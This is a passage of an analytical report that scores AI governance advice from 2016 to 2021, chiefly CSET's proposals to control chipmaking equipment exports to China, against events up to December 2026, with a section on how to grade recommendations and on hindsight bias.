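# AI governance recommendations of 2016 to 2021, scored against what happened

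## What was recommended, and by whom

AI governance means the laws, standards, company practices and institutions through which people steer the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI). *Future Trends in Global AI Governance* (Schiff 2026) dates AI policy as a field to about 2016. During its first five years, a small group gave governments and researchers detailed advice on computer chips, AI software, the open publication of research, and China. Most of them worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, or OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco. Others sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which the US Congress set up. They finished this work before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which brought AI to wide public attention.

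### How developers make an AI system

Older AI programs relied on knowledge that people wrote into them. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, drew heavily on advice from grandmasters. Modern systems mostly come from machine learning, in which developers give a program examples and the program adjusts itself until its output fits them. CSET's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, a 2020 primer for policymakers, breaks this process into data, algorithms and computing power (usually shortened to "compute").

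The primer's worked example is GPT-3, a text generator that OpenAI built in 2020. For data, the engineers collected almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of text. The algorithm had 175 billion adjustable numbers and was trained to predict the next word of a passage. After each wrong prediction, it adjusted the numbers to improve its guesses. The compute was days of processing on high-performance computers. Training produced a file of 175 billion numbers, called the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, and can alter it with a little more training.

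A government that wants to control AI can try to control any of these, but some are much harder to control than others. Algorithms are ideas, and Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, a CSET brief, pointed out that many are decades old, that researchers publish them, and that companies give away the software libraries that implement them. To control algorithms, a government has to control what people write, discuss and upload. Data is just as easy to copy, although some of it starts out secret, and Flynn noted that US munitions rules already covered militarily sensitive data.

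Model weights fall somewhere in between. They are expensive to produce but cost almost nothing to copy. At two bytes each, GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes, which fits on one portable drive. A developer decides who may use the model until it publishes the weights, after which nobody can recall the copies.

Compute comes from physical chips. Training a large model takes thousands of AI chips, which are processors that do the calculations of machine learning especially fast. Each chip has billions of transistors, the tiny circuit elements that do the calculating. Chips with smaller transistors are faster and cheaper to run, so the industry names each manufacturing generation, or node, by a size in nanometres (14, 7, 5), with smaller numbers for newer nodes. Very few firms can make chips at the newest nodes. *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer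 Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020) counted 94 companies that could make chips at 180 nanometres or below, or planned to, but only three at 5 nanometres.

When Khan and Flynn wrote, a leading chip factory cost more than $10 billion to build, and chipmaking equipment could account for as much as 80 percent of that. Firms from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands held over 90 percent of the world market for this equipment, which includes the lithography machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, made the machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which the most advanced chips require.

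An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before sending an item abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces most of the export controls that affect AI. A control can cover all shipments of an item to a country, or only those to certain buyers or for certain uses. For example, a phone maker may be allowed to receive a chip that a weapons laboratory may not. *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021) reviewed ten ways the US government could steer AI under existing law and ranked them by how likely the government was to use them for national security. Export controls came third, behind research funding and limits on foreign investment.

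### Who wrote the advice

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future, including extinction. FHI had about 40 staff at its peak, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history by Sandberg (2024), one of its researchers. Allan Dafoe joined in 2017 to start an AI governance programme, which became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). GovAI reported five full-time researchers in its annual report for 2018. It left the university and became independent in 2021. FHI closed on 16 April 2024, after Oxford's philosophy faculty declined to renew the remaining contracts.

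Georgetown University launched CSET in January 2019 with a grant of $55 million over five years, recommended by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that lists risks from advanced AI among its focus areas. Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* described the centre's task as analysing and advising on the security implications of new technologies. The founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and had earlier belonged to FHI. CSET was giving advice by 10 January, when Matheny (2019) answered the Commerce Department's request for comments on export controls for emerging technologies with a letter about AI software, chips and chipmaking equipment.

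OpenAI employed policy researchers alongside its engineers. The best known was Jack Clark, who helped found Anthropic in 2021.

Congress gave the NSCAI a mandate to advise it and the President on AI for national security. The commission's *Final Report* names fifteen members, including the chair, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Andy Jassy of Amazon Web Services. The commission submitted the report on 1 March 2021 after a unanimous vote, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Issues Report* gives its length as 756 pages. Two commissioners, Andrew Moore and Eric Horvitz, abstained on two chapters because of perceived conflicts of interest.

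These four sources of advice overlapped considerably. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) had twenty-six authors, fourteen of whom worked at FHI, OpenAI or the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which Sandberg calls a sibling of FHI. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) had 59 authors, including ten of those twenty-six. By then Miles Brundage had moved from FHI to OpenAI, Carrick Flynn from FHI to CSET, and Helen Toner from Open Philanthropy to CSET. The transcript of the Brookings podcast *Global China's Advanced Technology Ambitions* (2020) lists Remco Zwetsloot at both CSET and GovAI.

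The acknowledgements show the same overlap. Seven people helped write or are thanked in at least three of six documents: those two reports, Matheny's letter, Flynn's brief, the paper by Khan and Flynn, and *AI Policy Levers* by Fischer and colleagues. The seven are Brundage, Dafoe, Flynn, Saif Khan, Jade Leung, Matheny and Toner. Flynn and Toner appear in five of the documents. The funding overlapped too, since Open Philanthropy was also FHI's most important funder and gave it £13.3 million in 2018.

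Being thanked in a paper is weak evidence of agreeing with it, and *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* notes that authorship does not imply endorsement of every part. But when two of these documents agree, a reader should not count two independent judgements, because their contributors overlap. This applies to the commission too, since Matheny of CSET sat on it and its advice on chipmaking equipment matched CSET's.

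The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a hostile account from 2025, attributes the Biden administration's export controls partly to former CSET staff in the White House and the Commerce Department. If that is right, the government adopted CSET's ideas partly because it had hired CSET's people, and the adoption is weaker evidence that the arguments persuaded outsiders.

### What AI could do when they wrote

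In early 2018, the most impressive AI systems could each do only one kind of task. Brundage and colleagues used image recognition to illustrate progress. In about five years, the best programs had gone from labelling around 70 percent of test pictures correctly to 98 percent, compared with 95 percent for people. Other programs played Go or were beginning to play the video game Dota 2 well. The report covered only technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years, and that period ended about three months after ChatGPT was released.

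In February 2020, Flynn described AI as a set of single-purpose tools, trained mostly on examples that people had labelled by hand. GPT-3 arrived a few months later. It was an early general-purpose model, meaning one trained system that can do many different tasks. Nobody had labelled its training text, and it could continue a news report or add a stanza to a poem in the poet's style. CSET reported that 88 percent of readers found some of its output convincingly human.

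By the end of 2024, such models were ordinary consumer products with hundreds of millions of users, and they were no longer mainly American. That December, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 as an open-weight model, meaning anyone could download its weights.

In December 2026 the strongest public models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, work as agents. They plan the steps toward a given goal and use other software to carry them out, and they often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Nearly all the advice from 2016 to 2021 was therefore written by people who had not seen AI in this form.

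### The recommendations

Some of the advice came as numbered lists, while some has to be inferred from essays and conduct. Bostrom's paper on openness, which circulated in 2016 and reached a journal in 2017, mostly set out considerations for and against. Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a 2018 GovAI report, was an assessment that policymakers could act on. That year, Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding argued against zero-sum thinking about China in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. OpenAI made its case about publication largely by example in 2019, when it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 and released a smaller one. This approach, called staged release, involves publishing a model in steps while watching for misuse.

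| Date | Who | Recommendation | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | Bostrom | Weigh the benefits of open AI development against the risks it may bring later | Openness |
| Feb 2018 | Brundage and colleagues | Policymakers and researchers should work together to prevent malicious uses of AI | Misuse |
| Feb 2018 | Brundage and colleagues | Explore risk assessment before publication in areas of special concern | Openness |
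| 2018 | Ding | Judge China's AI ability by its drivers, such as hardware, data and scientists | China |
| 2018 | Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding | Do not treat AI as a zero-sum contest with China | China |
| Jan 2019 | Matheny | Keep export controls off AI software, with rare exceptions | Software |
| Feb 2019 | OpenAI | Release a powerful language model in steps, smaller versions first | Openness |
| Feb 2020 | Flynn | Add no new controls on general-purpose AI software | Software |
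| Feb 2020 | Flynn | Hold back from broad controls on AI chips until controls on chipmaking equipment are in place | Chips |
| Apr 2020 | Khan and Flynn | The United States, Japan and the Netherlands should presumptively deny China licences for key chipmaking equipment | Equipment |
| Apr 2020 | Brundage and colleagues | Measure one AI project's compute in great detail, and fund far more compute for academics | Compute |
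| Mar 2021 | NSCAI | Control exports of chipmaking equipment, alone and with allies | Equipment |
| Mar 2021 | NSCAI | Make the United States "AI-ready" by 2025 | China |
| Mar 2021 | NSCAI | Give researchers a shared national pool of compute and data | Compute |

These fourteen lines fall into seven sets by subject, and they are included because the claims behind them can be checked. Khan and Flynn's advice rests on facts about who makes lithography machines and a forecast of what Chinese factories could do without them. Even *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, whose recommendations are loose, contains specific predictions, such as that AI would make attacks cheaper and so allow more people to carry them out. Each set can therefore be scored on its premises, predictions and uptake, as of the end of 2024 and again as of December 2026. Together the sets cover the main things a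 government might try to control: compute, software, publication and a rival's access to all three.

The table includes only recommendations that can be checked, which excludes most of what people called AI policy in those years. Schiff describes algorithmic bias, privacy and the explainability of automated decisions as perhaps the field's most prominent concerns, with whole journals and conferences devoted to them. None appears in the table, and neither do the ethics principles that companies and governments adopted. Labour policy is also missing, although an Oxford programme linked to FHI produced Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate that automation put 47 percent of jobs at risk. Sandberg calls the estimate widely cited and widely misunderstood.

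The filter also excludes some recommendations from documents that qualified. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* makes ten recommendations, and only the two on compute appear above. The other eight, which include outside audits of AI systems, rewards for people who find flaws in them and sharing information about accidents, would need a separate study.

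## How a recommendation can be scored

When a weather forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain, anyone can check the next day whether it rained. One dry day is little evidence against the forecaster, but after a few hundred forecasts a critic can count how often it rained on the 70 percent days. The forecast also has no effect on the weather.

A recommendation is harder to score than a forecast because later events cannot make a claim about what a government should do true or false. In 2020, for example, Flynn advised the US government to add no new controls on general-purpose AI software. This advice rested partly on values, but it also contained a forecast of what would happen if the government added controls and if it did not. Only the part of the forecast about the option the government chose could be checked.

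Policy choices also aren't repeated a few hundred times. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff illustrated the problem with one-off events in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). If someone claims that the chance of a nuclear war during the 1960s was 7 percent, or 98.6 percent, nobody can prove the claim wrong, because the fact that no such war happened rules out only a chance of 100 percent.

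### Premises, predictions and uptake

A scorer can split a recommendation into parts and grade those that can be checked against what happened. A premise is a claim about the world that the advice relies on, such as Khan and Flynn's claim that firms in three countries made nearly all chipmaking equipment. A conditional prediction is a claim about what would happen if somebody followed the advice, or if nobody did. Uptake is whether anyone followed the advice.

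| Part | Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | Held | Events up to the scoring date agree with it |
| | Partly held | It was true of some cases only, or for part of the period |
| | Failed | Events contradict it |
| Conditional prediction | Borne out | The condition came about and the forecast result followed |
| | Partly borne out | Some of the result followed, or it came much later or smaller than forecast |
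| | Contradicted | The condition came about and the result did not follow |
| | Untested | The condition never came about, the time has not run out, or the wording is too vague to fail |
| Uptake | Adopted | The actor did what the advice asked |
| | Partly adopted | The actor did some of it |
| | Not adopted | The actor did none of it |
| | Reversed | The actor did it and later undid it |

A recommendation often has several premises, and each needs its own grade because a false premise may undermine the advice or barely affect it. Uptake is graded only on what the actor did, so the grade is "adopted" even if a government adopts a control for its own reasons or because it hired the people who proposed it. The grades don't measure whether the recommendation was right, which also depends on costs and values, and people who agree on every score can still disagree about those.

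An invented case shows how one part of a recommendation can be right while another is wrong. In 2018 an engineering firm advises two river towns, Upford and Lowford, to raise their flood walls from four metres to five. The firm's premise is that floodwater reaches each town centre by coming over the wall. It predicts that a centre behind a five-metre wall will stay dry until 2030, and that one behind a four-metre wall will flood at least once by then.

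Upford's council finds the wall too expensive and does nothing. The river stays low for years, and by the end of 2024 the advice looks like a sales pitch. In spring 2025 the water reaches 4.6 metres, pours over the existing wall and floods the shops, which shows that the engineers were right.

Lowford's council raises the wall in 2020. In 2023 the river rises no higher than 3.5 metres, but water backs up through old drains under the wall and floods the centre. The council followed the recommendation, but the advice was wrong because its premise, though true in Upford, was false in Lowford. In 2025 a new council, elected on a promise to bring back the river view, removes the extra metre.

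| Town | Scoring date | Premise | Prediction | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upford | End of 2024 | Held | Untested | Not adopted |
| Upford | December 2026 | Held | Borne out | Not adopted |
| Lowford | End of 2024 | Failed | Contradicted | Adopted |
| Lowford | December 2026 | Failed | Contradicted | Reversed |

If recommendations were scored only on whether they were adopted, the engineers would have had one success at the end of 2024, and that was in the town where they were wrong.

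### Scorecards that measure one part

The US Congress ordered a tally of that sort. It had created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission to find a strategy for defending the country's computer networks, and in March 2020 the commission published 82 recommendations. Congress later required it by law to report every year on how many the government had carried out. A recommendation counts as "implemented" if it is in a law or an executive order, or if the government has taken some other definitive action. According to *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2025), the implemented share rose from 22 percent in 2021 to 30.5, 40.2 and 47.6 percent over the next three years, then fell to 35.4 percent in 2025, a drop from 39 recommendations to 29.

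The tally shows this kind of movement well because it covers the same 82 recommendations each year. Nobody can quietly drop the neglected ones, and reversals that a single count would miss become visible. For example, the commission wanted the government to strengthen its Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center. The Biden administration re-established the centre in fiscal year 2022, but in August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence announced that it would close.

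A count of implemented recommendations does not show whether the advice worked. In the *2024 Annual Report on Implementation*, Ma and Montgomery (2024) reported that the government had implemented or nearly implemented about 80 percent of the recommendations. They also reported that the threat to critical infrastructure had grown since 2020, with a 74 percent increase in reports of ransomware attacks in 2023. The advice may have done little, or the attacks might have been worse without it. The count also gives every recommendation the same weight, so creating the post of National Cyber Director counts for as much as updating a strategy document.

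The scale has no grade for a bad recommendation. Its lowest grade is for one that is stuck for now but, in the report's words, "ready to be taken up if future crises spur action". This is a natural scale for people grading their own advice, as Montgomery, who was the commission's executive director, was doing.

Two tools from 2026 for assessing AI policy proposals also measure less than a reader might expect. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) scores how strongly a text stresses each of five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, competition, and industrial policy. Its software splits a document into 200-word passages and compares the meaning of each with 31 written criteria. It gave the AI part of a US defence act 60 out of 100 for national security and 53 for safety and security.

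The scores help a legislator who has hundreds of bills to compare, but they measure the topics a text covers. Carvão and colleagues state that they do not assess effectiveness. The software also does not distinguish a provision that promotes something from one that restricts it, so a bill that lifted export controls on chips could score as high on export controls as a bill that imposed them.

Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) come closer to scoring results in *GPS-BENCH*. They collected 1,233 laws, bills and other policy documents and tested whether language models could predict whether a policy would pass, which of 34 kinds of actor it would affect, and whether it would help or harm each of them. Their running example is the US export controls on advanced chips of October 2022, which affected foreign toolmakers not named in the rule.

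A model given the bill and the events leading up to it predicted passage with a balanced accuracy of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was only slightly better than the 0.86 reached by a rule using only the jurisdiction. On help or harm, the best model without extra training scored 0.77 on a scale that also ends at 1.

In this report's terms, passage counts as uptake, and help or harm is a small part of the conditional prediction. A model can correctly predict that the chip controls will hurt Nvidia without predicting whether they will slow China's chipmakers, which was their purpose. Le and colleagues' system also writes out the steps by which a policy is supposed to take effect, but they don't score those steps. Premises are mostly claims about such steps, so neither tool grades them.

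### What happened when researchers scored the experts

Other researchers have scored predictions alone. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the largest such study and published it in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Over about two decades, he collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. He avoided vague answers by fixing the options in advance. For most questions, the expert gave a probability for each of three outcomes: things would stay as they were, there would be more of something (such as economic growth), or there would be less of it.

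On average, the experts did slightly worse than they would have by giving all three outcomes equal odds. Simple statistical rules that extended past trends also did better than the experts. Experts who explained everything by one big idea did worse than those who drew on many smaller ones.

Tetlock also recorded how experts explained their wrong forecasts. Some said that the outcome had nearly happened, that they were only off on the timing, or that the conditions of their forecast had never been met. The last explanation is sometimes valid, which is why there is a grade of "untested". But anyone whose advice a government followed only in part can also give it, so a scorer has to check it against what the author originally wrote.

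Reviews of futurists, who make bolder claims over longer periods, disagree. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, looked at a scoring of old predictions that the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein had made, and judged the record of futurists "fine". Later that year the programmer Dan Luu scored a different list of futurists and found that most were right about a tenth of the time or less.

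In an extreme case, the inventor Ray Kurzweil graded his own predictions in 2010 and counted 86 percent as correct or essentially correct, while Luu gave him 7 percent. They scored different lists, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Much of it comes from how much credit each scorer gave to loosely worded predictions.

### What can distort a score

Vague wording makes a recommendation hard to score. Brundage and colleagues recommended in 2018 that policymakers and researchers work together to prevent malicious uses of AI, but did not say how much collaboration would be enough, so almost any later conference could count as uptake. For a vague prediction, the remedy is to grade the most specific version its authors gave. If there is none, the grade is "untested", even if the words seem to fit what happened later, because the prediction could not have failed.

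The half of a prediction whose condition never came about cannot be checked by observation. Nobody in Upford saw a five-metre wall hold back the river, because nobody built one. An engineer can argue strongly that it would have held, since the flood crested at 4.6 metres, but that is an inference from how walls work. Comparisons can also provide evidence. If governments block one kind of machine and allow another that is otherwise alike, differences in what happens to the two can help show what the block did. Such evidence belongs in the discussion of a case, but the grade for the unseen half stays at "untested", because otherwise the scorer would be grading the prediction against an imagined history.

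#### Knowing how it turned out

Every scorer knows what happened after a recommendation was made, and this changes how the original situation looks to them. In Fischhoff's first experiment, people read a 150-word account of a real but obscure event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Some read only the account, while others also read a sentence saying that a particular outcome had happened, which was false in three cases out of four.

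Readers who were given no ending put the chance of a British victory at 34 percent. Readers who believed that the British had won said it had been 57 percent likely. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons of this kind, readers who had been told an outcome rated it more likely than readers who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Knowing the ending also changed how important readers thought the facts in the account were. One sentence said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", and readers told of a British victory thought it much more important than readers given no ending did.

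A second experiment asked people to answer as if they did not know what had happened. They still raised the odds they gave it by 9.2 points, nearly as much as people without that instruction. So a scorer who tries to judge a 2018 recommendation fairly may still be influenced by knowing what happened later.

Later attempts to repeat this work make the effect look smaller and less dependable. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a database entry that tracks replications of the paper, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) repeated the same experiment, the paper's second, with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, and its pooled estimate was only 0.12. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham,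 1991) found a small overall effect across 122 studies, a correlation of 0.17. Hindsight probably does bias judgement, but a scorer should not assume that it shifts every judgement by ten points.

Defining the grades before looking at the results stops a scorer from adjusting them for a favourite author, but it can't make the scorer forget what happened. Scientists take a similar precaution when they preregister a study, recording their hypotheses and methods before they see the data. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* describes a test of whether this protects against hindsight. Blank and colleagues (2026) asked 351 researchers who were presenting conference posters how expected their results now seemed, and the answers had no relation to whether they had preregistered (a correlation of −0.01).

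The text of a 2018 forecast is better evidence of what its author predicted than the author's later memory. In *Hindsight*, Fischhoff (1974) reports that people gave odds on what would happen during President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, then tried to recall those odds weeks or months later. For events they believed had happened, they remembered giving higher odds than they had. Anything others wrote at the time in disagreement with a forecast is also useful, because it shows which outcomes still seemed open.

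#### Bad luck

A good decision can also turn out badly. Fischhoff describes an Oregon prison warden who gave a model prisoner, a convicted murderer, an overnight pass in 1974. The prisoner fled, then kidnapped and probably killed a couple. A local newspaper wrote that the man's record, "as we read it now", showed that he could not be trusted. But the record included years of good behaviour, and the warden may reasonably have thought the chance of escape was small.

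Outcome bias, the mistake of judging a decision by its result, has replicated better than hindsight bias. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated a 1988 experiment by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey and again found that people's ratings of a decision depended on how it turned out.

Grading premises and predictions separately helps because a prediction can fail through bad luck even when its premises hold. The reason a premise failed also matters. If Lowford's engineers never looked at the drains, the fault is theirs. If a builder cut a new drain under the wall after they finished their report, the premise is still graded "failed", but the grade is much weaker evidence about their judgement.

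#### Which advice, and when

The choice of cases can bias the result even if every case is graded correctly. The opening table includes only recommendations that events can test, which in principle prevents choosing its fourteen cases by their outcomes. But this rule favours advice about hardware, which can be checked against market shares and machine counts. The list also favours well-known advice. People remember CSET's papers on chips partly because the US government later acted on chips, so the share of the fourteen that governments adopted is not a reliable estimate of the usual adoption rate for AI policy advice. The Solarium Commission's tally avoids this problem because it covers all of the commission's recommendations.

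The date of scoring matters as much as the list of recommendations. Scoring the Solarium recommendations only in 2024 would have shown steady progress, but the same method showed the first decline a year later. The date can also favour adoptions over failures. Le and colleagues point out that a law counts as adopted on the day it passes, while a bill counts as failed only when its legislature adjourns, which can take two years. They wanted to test their models only on bills that could not have been in the training data, but found only three failures recent enough to use. They dropped that test and set aside 68 predictions to score after the current US Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

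Advice about chips is lopsided in the same way. One working factory can contradict a forecast that China will fail to make some kind of chip by 2030, but the forecast can't be fully confirmed until the end of 2030. At the end of 2024, many such forecasts had not had time to fail. Scoring again in December 2026 makes it possible to score some of them, takes into account the policies that governments had reversed by then, and leaves the forecasts with later deadlines marked "untested".

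## Restrict chipmaking equipment (2020)

In February 2020 Flynn advised the US government to make chipmaking equipment the main target of its export controls on AI. Two months later Khan and Flynn made the case in detail, with figures. Both papers start from the small number of firms that can make the machines. Flynn put the US share of the world market at 47 percent, Japan's at 30 percent and the Netherlands' at 17 percent, with South Korea and Germany below 3 percent each. Khan and Flynn estimated that Chinese firms made about 2 percent, and that their machines were too outdated for the most advanced factories.

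Lithography had even fewer suppliers. Only ASML and the Japanese firm Nikon sold machines that could print chips at 90 nanometres or below in volume. ASML's most advanced machines cost $116 million each, and it built a few dozen a year, too few to keep up with orders. Flynn concluded that China would struggle to copy such machines, and that their size and rarity would make them hard to smuggle or steal.

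Khan and Flynn did not expect Chinese subsidies to close the gap. They argued that central planners spend money badly, that China lacked engineers with the right experience, that the machines are extremely complex, and that the leading firms had a long head start. Only 8 percent of the first $12.7 billion that China's national chip fund spent went to equipment and materials combined, while 65 percent went to chip factories.

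If all three governments refused licences, Chinese chipmakers could neither buy the machines nor find Chinese substitutes, and China would have to keep importing advanced chips. The exporting countries could refuse those chips to the Chinese military while selling them to ordinary businesses. Khan and Flynn expected equipment firms to lose little or nothing in the long run. World demand for chips does not depend on where the factories are, so a factory not built in China would be built elsewhere and need the same machines.

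The advice was very broad. Its top priority was lithography machines that can make chips at 45 nanometres or below, a node that had entered mass production in 2007. Eight Chinese companies already worked at that node or planned to. Sellers already needed licences for many of these machines, but officials usually granted the licences. Khan and Flynn wanted officials to deny them by default.

### How the capacity forecast works

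Khan and Flynn used a simple model to forecast Chinese chip production. They used an industry database of chip factories from May 2019 to add up how many wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are printed, each country's firms could process in a month. Chinese firms had 15.2 percent of world capacity. When Khan and Flynn removed all Chinese capacity at 45 nanometres or below, the share fell to 10.6 percent.

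Because a wafer count treats old and new chips alike, the paper also measured "quality-adjusted" capacity, the number of transistors that a country's factories can make in a month. A wafer from a modern factory counts for far more by this measure because its transistors are smaller and more tightly packed. China's share was only 3 percent, and in the model it fell to 0.2 percent. China would lose roughly a third of its wafer capacity but more than nine-tenths of its transistor capacity.

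Khan and Flynn acknowledged that they had simplified by assuming that each site made only the smallest transistors it could handle, and by including planned production that had not started. Both choices probably led them to overstate what China had to lose. By their own account, much of the 14-nanometre production at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, was still an aspiration. They also sorted factories by the owner's nationality. Foreign firms such as Samsung and TSMC ran advanced factories in China, and if governments exempted those factories from the restrictions, the share of the world's transistors made on Chinese soil would fall only from 6.1 to 3.3 percent.

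The model's most important assumption is that the machines already in China will wear out, since export controls cannot remove them. Khan and Flynn expected this because they thought controls would stop the makers from repairing the machines and Chinese engineers could not maintain them alone. They gave no date. Their precedent was Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese chipmaker that the United States put under strict controls in 2018, while it was still equipping a $6 billion factory. American and Dutch equipment firms withdrew their staff at once, and Jinhua halted production.

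### What governments did

In July 2019, before either paper appeared, US officials persuaded the Dutch government to stop ASML from shipping an EUV machine to SMIC, according to *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a late 2024 analysis by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Khan and Flynn praised the Dutch decision and wanted older machines blocked too.

In December 2020 the Commerce Department restricted sales of American equipment to SMIC, but only items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. Many machines work at several nodes, so SMIC could still buy much of what it needed.

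In October 2022 BIS issued a much wider rule covering both AI chips and chipmaking equipment. The equipment provisions controlled exports of some machines to all of China and restricted sales to factories making processors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below. They also barred American citizens and residents from helping such factories. Until then, American firms could help Chinese clients plan advanced factories and install and repair the machines, and some did contract research for them. Japan and the Netherlands added similar but not identical rules in 2023. CSIS judged these as important as the American rule, because they kept Dutch and Japanese firms from selling what American firms no longer could.

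All these rules left China free to buy most equipment for older chips. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) forecast that Chinese factories would spend $9.6 billion in 2021 on equipment for 45 nanometres and below, but only $1.1 billion on equipment for 16 nanometres and below. By that estimate, the American threshold covered about a ninth of the trade that Khan and Flynn had wanted to stop.

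By then Khan had become less insistent on a 45-nanometre threshold. He called it the boldest option but thought that a threshold of 28 or 16 nanometres would stay effective for longer, because China already had many factories at 45 and was further from making its own machines for the newer nodes. He predicted that with a 16-nanometre threshold, China would struggle to maintain the little capacity it had and would fail to build more, while foreign equipment firms would lose little revenue. It is fairer to judge what governments did against that forecast than against the one from 2020.

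### What China bought and made by the end of 2024

Chinese chipmakers responded by buying more equipment. According to CSIS, revenue at the three largest American equipment firms, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024. ASML and the two leading Japanese firms also did better in China than elsewhere.

According to CSIS, Chinese toolmakers made 3.2 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment sales in 2023 and 9.6 percent of sales inside China. If they sold almost nothing abroad, factories in China must have bought about a third of the world's chipmaking equipment that year.

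Much of this was stockpiling. The US government had announced that it would update its controls every year, so Chinese buyers ordered early. In July 2024 the chief executives of the equipment makers ASML and ASM told investors that Chinese customers would probably buy less while they put their earlier purchases to use. Some of the machines were probably not yet installed.

Khan and Flynn expected equipment firms to lose Chinese sales and recover them elsewhere. Instead, sales in China rose at first. The three American firms also increasingly shipped equipment from factories in places like Singapore and Malaysia. As a result, their equipment sales to China, which were about equal to US exports of such equipment to China in 2016, were 3.1 times those exports by 2024. CSIS attributes much of the early shift to American rules that applied only to goods shipped from the United States.

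The controls did not keep SMIC at 14 nanometres either. It was shipping its first 7-nanometre chips by the summer of 2022, a few months before the October rule. In late 2023 Huawei, which had lost access to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC three years earlier, began selling a phone processor made with SMIC's improved 7-nanometre process. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) trace this history in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, a teardown of Huawei's later chips.

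SMIC managed this without EUV by using immersion machines, which print with deep ultraviolet light (DUV) through a layer of water. A single exposure can print features for roughly the 28-nanometre node. To go smaller, engineers coat both sides of each printed line and then remove the line, leaving two thinner lines in its place. Repeating the process gives four lines. Each repetition adds steps, cost and chances of misaligned layers.

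Khan and Flynn described this route in a note to their paper. They wrote that immersion machines can make chips down to 7 nanometres, and that existing rules missed the more advanced machines. They called this a loophole and asked governments to close it. The Dutch government did not do so until 2023, and then only for some models.

### The position in December 2026

Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, released in late 2025, was made on a newer SMIC process called N+3. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) classed the process as an evolution of SMIC's 7-nanometre technology, still well short of the 5-nanometre processes that TSMC and Samsung sell. Ahmad and Wagner measured about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's 6-nanometre process.

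Whether this contradicts the forecast that China could not go beyond 7 nanometres without EUV depends on what counts as a new node. In Khan's report, a new node has roughly double the transistor density of the last one. N+3 shrinks SMIC's basic circuit block by 9.5 percent in each direction, which raises density by about 22 percent. By the report's standard, SMIC has improved its 7-nanometre process without reaching a new node.

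The chip also uses a lot of power for its performance. Apple's low-power processor core is 20 percent faster than Huawei's fastest core on whole-number arithmetic and draws 1 watt instead of 4.5, so it does more than five times the work per watt. Ahmad and Wagner outline another SMIC process, still without EUV, that would match the density of TSMC's 5-nanometre node. They expect it to be harder and slower to develop than N+3. If SMIC mass-produces chips with it, the 2020 forecast will have been wrong.

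Huawei is also looking for gains that don't depend on smaller transistors. Its Kirin 9050 Pro, which went on sale in October 2026, stacks layers of processing circuits. *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones* (Chu, 2026), a Chinese state media report, calls it the first mass-produced flagship phone chip to do this fully. Stacking fits more transistors into the same area, but it doesn't show that SMIC can print smaller ones.

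#### Chinese lithography machines

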